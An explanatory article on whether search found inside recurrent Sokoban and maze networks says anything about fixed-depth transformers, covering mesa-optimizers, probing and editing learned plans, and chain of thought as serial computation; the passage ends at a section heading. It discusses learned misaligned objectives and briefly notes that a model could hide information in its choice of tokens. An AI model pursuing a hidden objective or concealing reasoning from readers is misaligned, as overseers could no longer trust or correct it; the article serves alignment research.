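# Does search found in recurrent puzzle-solving networks tell us about fixed-depth transformers?

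## Why might findings about search in recurrent networks not apply to language models?

A neural network computes an output by passing numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. Each layer applies a function whose parameters, or weights, come from training. One run from input to output is a forward pass. Some networks apply the same layers several times before producing an output. Researchers have closely studied a few small networks of this kind that solve mazes or play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. They have found plans inside these networks, and perhaps search.

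Most language models are built differently from the small recurrent networks. They are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with one forward pass per token. These transformers usually have a fixed depth, meaning they have a set number of distinct layers and apply each layer once per pass. Researchers disagree about whether the findings from recurrent networks are evidence about fixed-depth transformers.

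### Mesa-optimizers, plans and search

The question matters mostly to people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The usual training method fits this definition, since it searches through possible weights for ones that reduce the error. If the trained network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective a *mesa-objective*. Because the definition depends on a system's internal process, good performance alone cannot show that a network is an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without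 optimizing anything.

Programmers choose the training objective. They do not choose the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to work during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective could be "reach a door" or "reach something red", and no maze with only red doors will tell the two apart. In a maze with blue doors and some other red objects, an agent with the wrong objective would find its way, quite competently, to the wrong thing. Search makes this worse than an ordinary malfunction, because a searching network can work out good actions for situations it never met in training. (Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that they assume search brings coherent objectives with it. It may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the danger they have in mind.)

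Should one expect training to produce search in a language model? Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons on both sides. In their toy model, training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend on an environment with $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that contributes $x$ bits of search by itself, in whatever situation it meets, costs $f(x)$ bits. The rest goes into tuning, spread over all $N$ situations, so the total for each situation is

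$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

As $N$ grows, the tuning term shrinks but $x$ does not, so varied tasks favor search. Few training sets are as varied as the text that language models learn from. But Hubinger and colleagues also thought that memory favors search, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a computation, and their example was a recurrent network. A language model has little time within a single forward pass. They also speculated that the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

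A network can have a plan without searching for one. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a *plan* as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a specified fact from the activations, can extract the plan with reasonable accuracy, and if editing the activations to change the probe's reading 
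also changes the plan to match. *Search* means generating several candidate plans, which may be partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. For example, a commuter who takes the same train every morning has a plan but does no searching. The distinction matters for the Sokoban work because the 2024 paper reports a causally represented plan and, with low confidence, no search, while *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) calls the same agent a mesa-optimizer.

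### Where information can go in a transformer

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at each step by the same rule: $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$. *Recurrence over time* carries the hidden state from one input to the next. *Recurrent depth*, or looping, applies the same layers several times to one input before producing an output. The main Sokoban agent uses both kinds of recurrence, running a stack of three layers three times per move and carrying its hidden state to the next move.

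A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers, the *residual stream*, for each token in the text. The list starts as a representation of that token alone, and each layer adds its results to it. The first part of a layer, *attention*, brings in information from earlier tokens. It compares a query for the current token with a key for that token and each earlier one, then adds to the stream an average of those tokens' values (further lists of numbers), weighted by how well each key matched. The second part, a small feedforward network, processes each token's stream separately. Later tokens don't affect earlier ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, and the software stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them for each new token.

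The cache is in a sense a hidden state carried over time, but each layer can use only part of it. For example, layer 2 at token 3 can use what layer 1 produced at tokens 1, 2 and 3, but nothing from layer 2 or above.

Suppose a model with three layers reads three tokens, each reporting one move in a game, and has to track the game's position. Suppose also that one layer is enough to update the position after one move. Layer 1 at token 1 computes the first position, $s_1$. Layer 1 at token 2 cannot use $s_1$, because layer 1 works only from the raw tokens. Layer 2 at token 2 uses $s_1$ to compute $s_2$, and layer 3 at token 3 then uses $s_2$ to compute $s_3$.

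| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | | | $s_3$ |
| Layer 2 | | $s_2$ | |
| Layer 1 | $s_1$ | | |

A fourth move would need a fourth layer. The model does more work on a longer text, since every token gets its own column of three layers, but the extra work happens in parallel. The *serial depth*, the number of steps that must happen in sequence because each needs the previous one's result, stays at three layers however long the text is. The model uses what layer 3 computes at token 1 only to predict the next token, and no layer at tokens 2 and 3 has access to it.

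The model can get around this by writing a token. Once it has written a fourth token, layer 1 takes that token as input and can use a result that took three layers to compute, and three more steps can follow. Text that a model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer is called a *chain of thought*. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes it as a transformer's only way to pass information from later layers to earlier ones. The paper counts depth in operations as small as single additions, rather than in whole layers. By that count, the depth of one pass grows only logarithmically with the length of the text, while in a network with recurrence over time it grows in proportion to the length.

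Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) give an everyday example of the limit in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. A user told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. The model gave advice about footwear for a river bank. When the user then asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, the model answered that this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues explain such mistakes using earlier experiments on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. They argue that the model identifies the bank as a river bank only in its deeper layers, and the shallow layers at later tokens cannot use that result. They acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often.

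The limit is also looser than the game example suggests, because some chains of updates have a shortcut. Mozer and colleagues point out that a transformer can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s without keeping a running tally. It can combine the digits into pairs in layer 1, the pairs into fours in layer 2, and so on, so three layers cover eight digits.

### The transfer argument

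The case against carrying the findings over to language models comes to this:

1. The evidence that training can produce search comes from networks that can apply the same learned step repeatedly.
2. A fixed-depth transformer cannot repeat a step within a forward pass.
3. The search in question depends on repeating a step.
4. So the evidence gives no reason to think that a fixed-depth transformer searches within a forward pass.

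People tend to leave the third line unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Even with it, the conclusion only removes one reason to believe that language models perform search, and is not evidence that they don't.

Beren Millidge wrote in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) that systems which optimize on the spot typically need many iterations. According to Millidge, current networks have a forward pass of fixed length and lack recurrence and support for branching, so a powerful mesa-optimizer would be quite hard to implement inside them. Millidge was "fairly uncertain" of this and expected that scale or new architectures might change it.

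*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from the Winter 2022 cohort of a training program for alignment researchers, argues that search would use a feedforward model's limited space inefficiently. Such a model cannot call the same module twice, so it would have to learn a clean search algorithm again in layer after layer. A model with room for only *n* steps of tree search would probably do better with *n* layers of good heuristics. The post concludes that findings about search in a toy model will be hard to apply to a larger one, where researchers should expect a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts. One reader objected in the comments that a network has room for such redundancy, particularly if a general search routine helps with many tasks. This reader would expect a model with enough layers to learn the textbook step-by-step algorithm for the knapsack problem (filling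 a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items).

Complexity theory gives the argument some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about planning in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice. If widely believed conjectures hold, no shallow circuit of reasonable size solves that problem in general. The researchers therefore expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass. Such a network could still do a little search on a small problem.

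FAR.AI, the research organization behind much of the Sokoban work, takes a more hopeful view. Its post *Pacing outside the box* presents the Sokoban agent as a clear-cut mesa-optimizer and a "model organism" for studying whether a network's own objective matches the one it was trained on. Like a geneticist's fruit fly, the agent is useful in this role only if some of what researchers learn from it holds for other systems. But in the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues leave open whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* gives another reason to doubt transfer, one unrelated to depth. According to that paper, a small maze network is technically a learned optimizer, but it can optimize for such a narrow range of goals that it is of little use for studying more capable optimizers.

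### Four differences, often treated as one

"Recurrent" and "fixed-depth" are shorthand for several differences at once, and the transfer argument is much better for some of them than for others.

On the plain *amount of serial depth*, language models are not obviously worse off. The Sokoban agent goes through nine layers in sequence before each move, whereas a large language model has dozens. If nine layers at a time are enough to improve a plan, a shortage of layers in a single pass cannot be the whole story. (The agent continues its computation from one move to the next, though, so its total depth keeps growing during a game.)

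*Weight sharing* means using the same learned parameters at several steps. It affects what training is likely to find, though it adds nothing to what a network can compute in a given number of steps, because any recurrent network can be unrolled into a feedforward one with a copy of the weights for each step. A network with shared weights has to learn a useful search step only once, whereas a network without them has to learn it separately in every layer that needs it. Hubinger and colleagues list weight sharing among the constraints that push training toward simple solutions, and a search procedure is a compact way to solve many puzzles.

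Another difference is that a recurrent network can *run longer on harder inputs*. The Sokoban agent solves more levels when experimenters give it thinking steps, which are extra steps where it sees the same board and computes without acting. A fixed-depth transformer runs every token through the same number of layers, however hard the input is. This difference is separate from weight sharing, because a network that always loops exactly four times shares its weights but can't run longer on harder inputs.

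Last, a recurrent agent carries a *hidden state* over time, so it can leave a plan half finished and resume it at the next move. Looping a transformer does not provide this. Mozer and colleagues point out that however often the layers repeat, the state at each token must still sit higher in the stack than the state at the previous token. Looping therefore lets the state carry across more tokens, but still only a limited number.

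| | Sokoban agent | Fixed-depth transformer, one pass | Looped transformer, one pass | Fixed-depth transformer writing a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | 9 layers per move, growing over the game | Number of layers | Layers run once, plus looped layers times loops | Grows with each written token |
| Weight sharing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, from pass to pass |
| Longer runs on harder inputs | Yes, with thinking steps | No | In some designs | Yes, by writing more |
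| Hidden state carried over time | Yes | Only upward, through the cache | Only upward, through the cache | Only upward, through the cache; written text carries the rest |

The right-hand column is a problem for applying the transfer argument to language models as people use them. A model that writes before it answers uses the same weights for every token and can write more when the problem is hard. It has no hidden state that carries over freely from step to step, but it can use the text it has written instead.

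### Where the argument could fail

The weakest argument is probably that search depends on repeating a step. A network could spread a search over distinct layers, with one layer proposing actions and a later one evaluating them. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* itself allows for this, because the layers can all keep track of the state in the residual stream. It predicts a search of limited depth that uses different heuristics at different layers. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without recurrence on Sokoban and found a plan in it that improves through the early and middle layers. This evidence is indirect because it shows a plan rather than search, but it does show that a plan can improve gradually without a loop.

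Search could also happen in the text a model writes. Millidge distinguishes mesa-optimizers that form within one forward pass from those that form across several, where tokens from earlier passes carry information to later ones. The transfer argument does not count against the second kind. This kind is better for safety because people can read the text, although Millidge notes that a model could hide extra information in its choice of tokens. Saparov and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers struggle to learn to search*, observe that even a model that writes out a path one step at a time may, in the worst case, have to search ahead within a single pass to find the next step.

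Finally, some language models can repeat a step within a pass. These are transformers with recurrent depth, and a frontier model reportedly works this way too, according to reports from 2026. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* says that its arguments "have to be rethought" for models with more recurrence. A looped transformer still lacks the hidden state that the Sokoban agent carries over time, but to argue from this difference that the findings don't apply, a skeptic would have to show that the agent's search, if it does search, depends on that state.

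## What did researchers find inside recurrent agents that play Sokoban?

In Sokoban, the player walks up, down, left or right on a grid of walls and floor and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, and boxes can't be pulled. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, and one careless push can make a level impossible long before the player runs out of moves. The levels in this research have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area. The general form of the game is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory.

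### An agent with no built-in planner

Many game-playing programs combine a model of the game, which predicts what each move leads to, with a hand-written search algorithm. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) used neither. Its agent was trained with *model-free reinforcement learning*, in which a network plays the game and training adjusts its weights to make moves more likely if they earned more reward than expected. The agent earned reward for putting boxes on targets and for finishing levels, and received a small penalty for every step. The network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the reward still to come, which training uses to judge whether a move turned out better than expected.

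Their architecture is the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent layer with *gates*, learned functions that control how much of the old hidden state to keep and how much new information to add. A ConvLSTM arranges its state as a grid, so each square of the board has its own numbers. It updates each square's numbers from the three-by-three patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

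DRC(D, N) stacks D of these layers and applies the whole stack N times per game step. Each application is a *tick*. If $i_t$ is the encoded board at step $t$ and $f$ is one pass through the stack, DRC(3,3) computes its new hidden state as

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

Each of the three layers has its own weights, which stay the same across the three ticks. The state $s_t$ then carries over to the next step. Two extra connections help information spread faster. One feeds the top layer's output into the bottom layer at the next tick, and the other sends a pooled summary of the whole board to every square.

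After a billion game steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of ordinary test levels. A network built to imagine future moves solved 84%, and two others with planning structures built in solved 57% and 56%. Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by the agent's behavior, not its internal workings. They asked whether it copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes use of extra time. The agent had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. Giving it up to ten thinking steps at the start of a level raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while an ordinary LSTM gained nothing.

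How much of this is due to repeating layers? Guez and colleagues also trained DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and applies each once per game step. It learned more slowly at first, but on medium-difficulty levels it ended up ahead, with 94% against 91.5% for DRC(3,3). A single layer repeated nine times did less well. Reusing layers within a step was a help early in training, then, but not a requirement for playing well. (DRC(9,1) still carries its hidden state between steps, so it is not a fixed-depth network in the sense that matters for transformers.)

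### Reading a plan from the hidden state

Good play with extra thinking time could come from planning, or from some complicated set of heuristics that happens to look like it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a DRC(3,3) agent that they had trained themselves. They guessed that an agent whose state has the shape of the board would plan square by square, and they defined two concepts to look for:

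- *Agent approach direction*: the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never" if it won't.
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

Neither can be read directly from the board, because both depend on what the agent goes on to do. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict them from the hidden state. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters and used the activations at a single square. They scored far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the information had to come from the network's own computation. Letting a probe use the neighboring squares as well barely improved it, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square. (The scores are F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and misses. Bush and colleagues averaged them over the five possible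 answers, since otherwise a probe could do well by answering "never" almost everywhere.)

When the researchers drew the probe's readings on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes for boxes had fewer mistakes than the agent's own route, and later steps corrected nearly all of the mistakes.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results at about the same time in another DRC(3,3) agent. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4% on hard levels, and it correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The shortest solution to a typical ordinary level takes 30 steps, so the plan covers most of a level.

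### Changing the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the hidden state and watched what the agent did. A linear probe has a vector of weights for each possible answer. Adding the vector for "left" to the activations at a square pushes the plan represented there toward "left".

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels these were routes for the agent to walk, and in others they were routes for a box it had to push. Without interference, the agent took the short route. To redirect it, the researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They produced 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For comparison, they repeated the edits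 with vectors from untrained, random probes of similar size.

| Successful interventions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes do surprisingly well in places, and their results vary greatly from one probe to the next. This makes the evidence on boxes modest in layer 1, though it is strong in layer 3.

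These are easy levels with only one decision to change. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on about 24,000 situations from hard levels, where adding a probe's vector was not enough. Instead, they made the smallest change to the activations that would raise the probe's reading for the chosen direction to a set strength and zero its readings for the other directions. Editing the plan for a box changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were edits that would have jammed a box against a wall. A more generous test counted a situation as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without such an obvious trap, and the success rate was 82.5%.

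Edits to the agent's own route worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% with the generous count, although Bush and colleagues had success rates above 90%. The two findings are compatible if the plan is mainly for the boxes. Most of the time, the agent has to walk wherever the next push requires, so editing its route does little. In the hand-made levels, it was free to walk either way. Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that once they stopped intervening, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed that instead.

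### Thinking steps and pacing

The represented plan improves while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of each of 1,000 levels and applied the probes after each tick. In all three layers, the probes predicted what the agent would later do with steadily increasing accuracy.

In one experiment, Bush and colleagues linked the extra time to distance. Each level had a corridor with a box and a target at its far end. A second target lay in the entrance, with a second box beside it and the agent next to that box. Pushing the nearby box straight onto the nearby target seals the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels with no thinking steps. To do the same with corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed one, two and three steps. Probes suggest this is because the planned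 route grew backward from the far end, and the agent's first move changed only after the route had reached the entrance.

Plans and the benefit from extra time also appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million game steps, up to 50 million. Copies whose plans were easier to read solved more additional levels when given five thinking steps. Many things improve together early in training, so this correlation would be weak evidence without the interventions.

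Taufeeque and colleagues trained an agent whose success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by 4.7% with six thinking steps. Its performance fell slightly with more than 16. Without thinking steps, the agent failed some levels that it could solve with them, and on those levels it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time seems to help largely by keeping the agent from making the level unsolvable before its plan is ready.

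The agent also makes time for itself. At the start of a level it sometimes walks in a small circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, even though each step costs reward. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began within the first five steps. Several results indicate that the agent paces because the extra computation pays off:

- On hard levels, the plan was worse than usual when a cycle began (an F1 score of 51%, against 68% at matching moments in other levels). It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles.
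- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles.
- When the experimenters replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- They trained new agents that could stand still at a lower cost than moving. These agents stood still more, while the total time they spent in cycles or standing still stayed about the same.

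Some cycles are probably accidents. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle performed poorly, so there is no evidence that the network represents when it is cycling. Training may have reinforced moves that are harmless while the plan is still poor.

### How the network draws a path

Probes show that the network has a plan and that the plan improves, but not what improves it. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's weights instead of using probes. The hidden state of DRC(3,3) has 32 *channels* in each layer, 96 in total. Each channel holds one number per square, so it is a map of the board. Most of these maps can be read by eye. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will be pushed right.

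The paper calls 59 of the channels *path channels*: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that mix several directions. Of the remaining 37, some mark targets or the next move, and the researchers could not interpret 21. Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's moves in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best result with probes. Editing the agent channels changed them in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% with probes. The probes apparently put some weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

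Suppose a box has three empty squares to its right and then a target. In the finished plan, the box-right channel is active at the box's own square and the three empty ones. The network builds this plan roughly as follows.

The network first starts the path at both ends. Its convolutions use *kernels*, small grids of weights that apply to every part of the board alike. Some kernels respond to boxes and activate the channel there, while others respond to targets and activate it on the approach to the target. *Plan extension kernels* then lengthen the path from each end. A forward kernel copies activation from each square to the square on its right, and a backward kernel copies it to the one on its left. In this example, the two halves meet after a single application. Other kernels let a path turn a corner by copying activation from one direction's channel into another's, such as from box-right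 to box-down. These turning kernels have smaller weights, so a path continues straight where it can.

On their own, the extension kernels would continue the path past the target and out behind the box. Negative contributions at targets, walls and squares next to boxes prevent this. Together, the kernels and these contributions encode where a push moves a box and which pushes are impossible, so they amount to part of a game model that nobody had given the network.

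The negative values also make the network backtrack. Extension kernels copy negative values as well as positive ones, so a negative value at a dead end spreads back along the path and erases it square by square. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this in a large level where the path grew backward from the target. At a junction, the path continued straight because the straight kernels are stronger, then hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. Negative activation then spread back toward the junction and weakened the path there until another direction could replace it, and that one led to the box. When they forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network drew a path through the wall.

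They repeated this edit in 512 levels, wherever a stretch of plan had collapsed next to a negative value. The edit prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 48.9% of cases in those for moves within about ten steps. Negative values in the second group have other jobs too. (The division into near and distant moves lets two boxes cross the same square in different directions. The later push waits in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over.)

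When two routes are equally good, both are active at first. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square, so the strongest suppresses the others within a couple of steps. The paper calls this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. When the researchers set the kernels between two of the competing channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The mechanism appeared after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. Four more agents trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and kernels.

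Each convolution extends a path by one square, so long paths take many repetitions. The three layers do this with separate weights, and each has its own path channels, which lets a path grow by several squares within one game step. So training produced the same kind of extension step more than once. A deep transformer would need far more than three copies for a long search, but these three are evidence against the idea that a network will only learn such a step if it can reuse the weights.

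Extra thinking steps do not always let the agent solve larger boards. Everything in the DRC except its final block can process a board of any size. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that block with simple probes for the next move and tested the agent on levels from a public collection. It solved 64 of the 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions, including some with three to four times the area. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16, however many thinking steps it had. The later paper explains that it failed because activation fades as the kernels copy it along, and training on small boards had made the kernels strong enough only for short paths. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 extended the limit to 25 by 25, but larger multipliers could leave the network stuck in a loop.

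### How much depends on the state carried between steps

Since looped transformers lack a hidden state that carries over freely between inputs, it matters whether the Sokoban agent could plan without one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by erasing what the path channels had carried over and letting the network recompute them from the current board. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. In a cruder test, at the start of every game step they replaced the entire hidden state with its average, and the agent solved no levels. The trained agent relies on its unfinished plans from earlier steps.

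That doesn't show that an agent has to work this way. To sort levels by difficulty, Guez and colleagues had trained a DRC(1,1) whose state they reset at every step, and it solved around 95% of ordinary levels. They defined medium-difficulty levels as those that this network failed ten times in a row. So researchers measured the effect of erasing memory on levels that a network without memory had already failed. That network also had just one recurrent layer and may have failed for lack of depth.

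### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues describe the agent's method as resembling parallel bidirectional search, since routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and several grow at once. They also saw what looked like the agent evaluating its plans. In some levels, the first plan sent a box down a corridor where the agent could never get behind it to push. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the agent first assigned two boxes to the same target, then reassigned one of them. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route, the agent changed the plan to go around it. Routes formed even in levels with no agent on the board.

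In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, though they said their confidence was low. They saw plans replace one another, but found no sign that the network held several plans at once or compared their values. To look for such values, they trained probes to predict the network's estimate of future reward. A probe that used the whole board predicted this almost perfectly, but probably just by counting the squares on the agent's planned route. Probes that used one square at a time did worse, and their readings showed no pattern that looked like values of competing plans. The number of thinking steps that a level required also didn't track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. This is weak evidence, because A* expands one position at a time and the agent extends paths all over the board at once.

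Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Taufeeque and colleagues also require the agent to choose among several candidate plans. An agent that repairs a single plan whenever it hits an obstacle could meet only the first standard.

In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found much of what the 2024 paper had failed to find. Two candidate routes can be active at once, and the winner-takes-all mechanism selects between them. The researchers argue that activation strength serves as a kind of value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the extension kernels carry both effects back to the square where the choice arises.

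However, the training reward penalizes every step, so a value that reflected it would be lower for longer routes. To test this, the researchers started the network off with two half-drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which had reached the target with stronger activation. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The agent usually prefers short routes because they usually connect first. This may also explain why the agent sometimes kept to its old, longer route when Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shortcut, as one would expect if a finished path suppresses its rivals.

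The DRC generates candidate routes and selects among them, but it evaluates them only by checking whether a route connects and is free of obstacles. "Search" seems a fair name for how it finds a route for one box. Most of the difficulty of Sokoban lies in planning for the whole board, because boxes get in each other's way, and it is much less clear whether the agent searches over plans of that kind. The 2025 paper does not explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and turn to another. The 2024 paper shows a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, which a search over complete plans should rule out.

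The claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer also needs care. Taufeeque and colleagues base it on both the planning process and the learned value, and they regard the missing step penalty as a harmless difference between the learned goal and the training reward. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective. In this agent, the preference for connecting boxes to targets is spread over the kernels that start, extend and stop paths, and the preference for short routes is a side effect of how fast paths grow.

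Some of the agent's choices remain unexplained. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly altering an obstacle that seems irrelevant, can change which plan it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that they analyzed only one architecture on one game, and that a transformer might learn a different algorithm.

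## What do recurrent networks trained on mazes learn?

Mazes are much simpler than Sokoban, and researchers have nearly identified the whole algorithm that one maze network uses. The maze networks also resemble a looped transformer more than the Sokoban agent does. They take in one picture of a maze and output one picture of its solution, so they have recurrent depth but no recurrence over time.

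### Training on small mazes, testing on larger ones

This work, known as "deep thinking", began at the University of Maryland in 2021. The input is an image of a maze with black walls, white corridors, a green start and a red end. The network has to mark every pixel on the path from start to end, and a single wrong pixel counts as a failure. A program generates each maze by randomly connecting a grid of cells into a tree, so the corridors have no loops and there is only one route between any two open squares (Schwarzschild, 2023, *Deep Thinking Systems*). In a 9×9 maze, the cells form a 5×5 grid, and the squares between them are either open or walled.

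The network has three parts. One convolutional layer, $p$, turns the image $x$ into a grid of features. A block of four convolutional layers, $r$, updates this grid $m$ times. Three more layers, $h$, turn the result into an answer:

$$f(x;m) = h(r^m(p(x)))$$

All the layers are convolutional, so the network can process a maze of any size. Researchers can also raise $m$ after training. The *effective depth* is the number of layers the input passes through, counting repeats. Here it is $4 + 4m$. For comparison, the researchers built feed-forward networks with the same layout but separate weights for each copy of $r$.

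When the test mazes were the same size as the training mazes, recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at each step, did about as well as feed-forward networks of equal depth. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, trained both kinds of network at effective depths from 8 to 44. They used mazes of 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13, and tested each network on new mazes of the size it had trained on. Deeper networks generally did better. In one version, whose filters covered a wider area, recurrent networks solved 75.1% of 9×9 mazes at depth 8 and 95.2% at depth 20, while feed-forward networks solved 75.6% and 95.0%.

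The added depth did more than carry information across the maze. Accuracy kept rising beyond a depth of 20, even though eight ordinary convolutions are enough to span a 9×9 maze and twelve are enough to span a 13×13 one.

For *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), the Maryland researchers trained recurrent and feed-forward networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 mazes. The recurrent networks began to outperform the feed-forward ones once the mazes were larger, solving more of them across effective depths from 20 to 44. With 20 iterations, or 84 layers, a recurrent network solved about half of the larger mazes, and with 25 iterations it solved over 70%.

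### Overthinking

Those first networks also sometimes flipped pixels back to the wrong answer if they kept running after solving a maze. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this *overthinking* in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They point out that the original network receives the maze only at the start. After that, its only record of the maze is its own state, and any distortion in that state carries over to the next iteration.

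Their first remedy, *recall*, feeds the maze back in at every iteration. If $\phi_k$ is the state after $k$ iterations, the update becomes

$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x]),$$

where the brackets mean that the network stacks the state and the image together. An extra layer in each iteration merges the two.

The second remedy changes the training. A network that always trains with 30 iterations can learn steps that work only at a particular point in the sequence. Bansal and colleagues therefore ran the network for a random number of iterations, treated the result as a fresh starting state, and trained the network to reach the solution in a further random number of iterations. Training could not adjust anything that happened in the first stretch, so the network had to learn to improve whatever state it was given. They added this *progressive loss* to the ordinary loss for a full run:

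$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{progressive}}$$

For mazes, a weight of only $\alpha = 0.01$ worked best. All the networks in this table trained on 9×9 mazes:

| Mazes solved | 9×9 | 13×13 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 99.9% | 38.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 100% | 85.6% | 0% |
| Recurrent, progressive loss | 100% | 86.1% | 0% |
| Recurrent, recall | 99.9% | 99.9% | 82.7% |
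| Recurrent, recall and progressive loss | 99.7% | 99.9% | 97.3% |

(The averages leave out networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their training mazes, which was about one in five of those with recall.)

Although no network had trained with more than 30 iterations, the best ones needed almost 1,000 for the 59×59 mazes. Given 2,000 iterations, they solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201 and got only one pixel wrong in 20 of the other 26. Bansal and colleagues also show an 801×801 maze that a network solved in 20,000 iterations, the equivalent of 100,004 layers.

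The feed-forward networks' poor result on 13×13 mazes is more informative than their zero on 59×59. They had the effective depth of a 30-iteration recurrent network, about 124 layers, so they had enough layers for a 13×13 maze. A more likely explanation is that small training mazes need only some of those layers, so the later layers never receive an unfinished maze during training and don't learn to continue solving one. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every iteration, so what it learns for its first iterations is still available at its thousandth.

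### Damaging the state halfway

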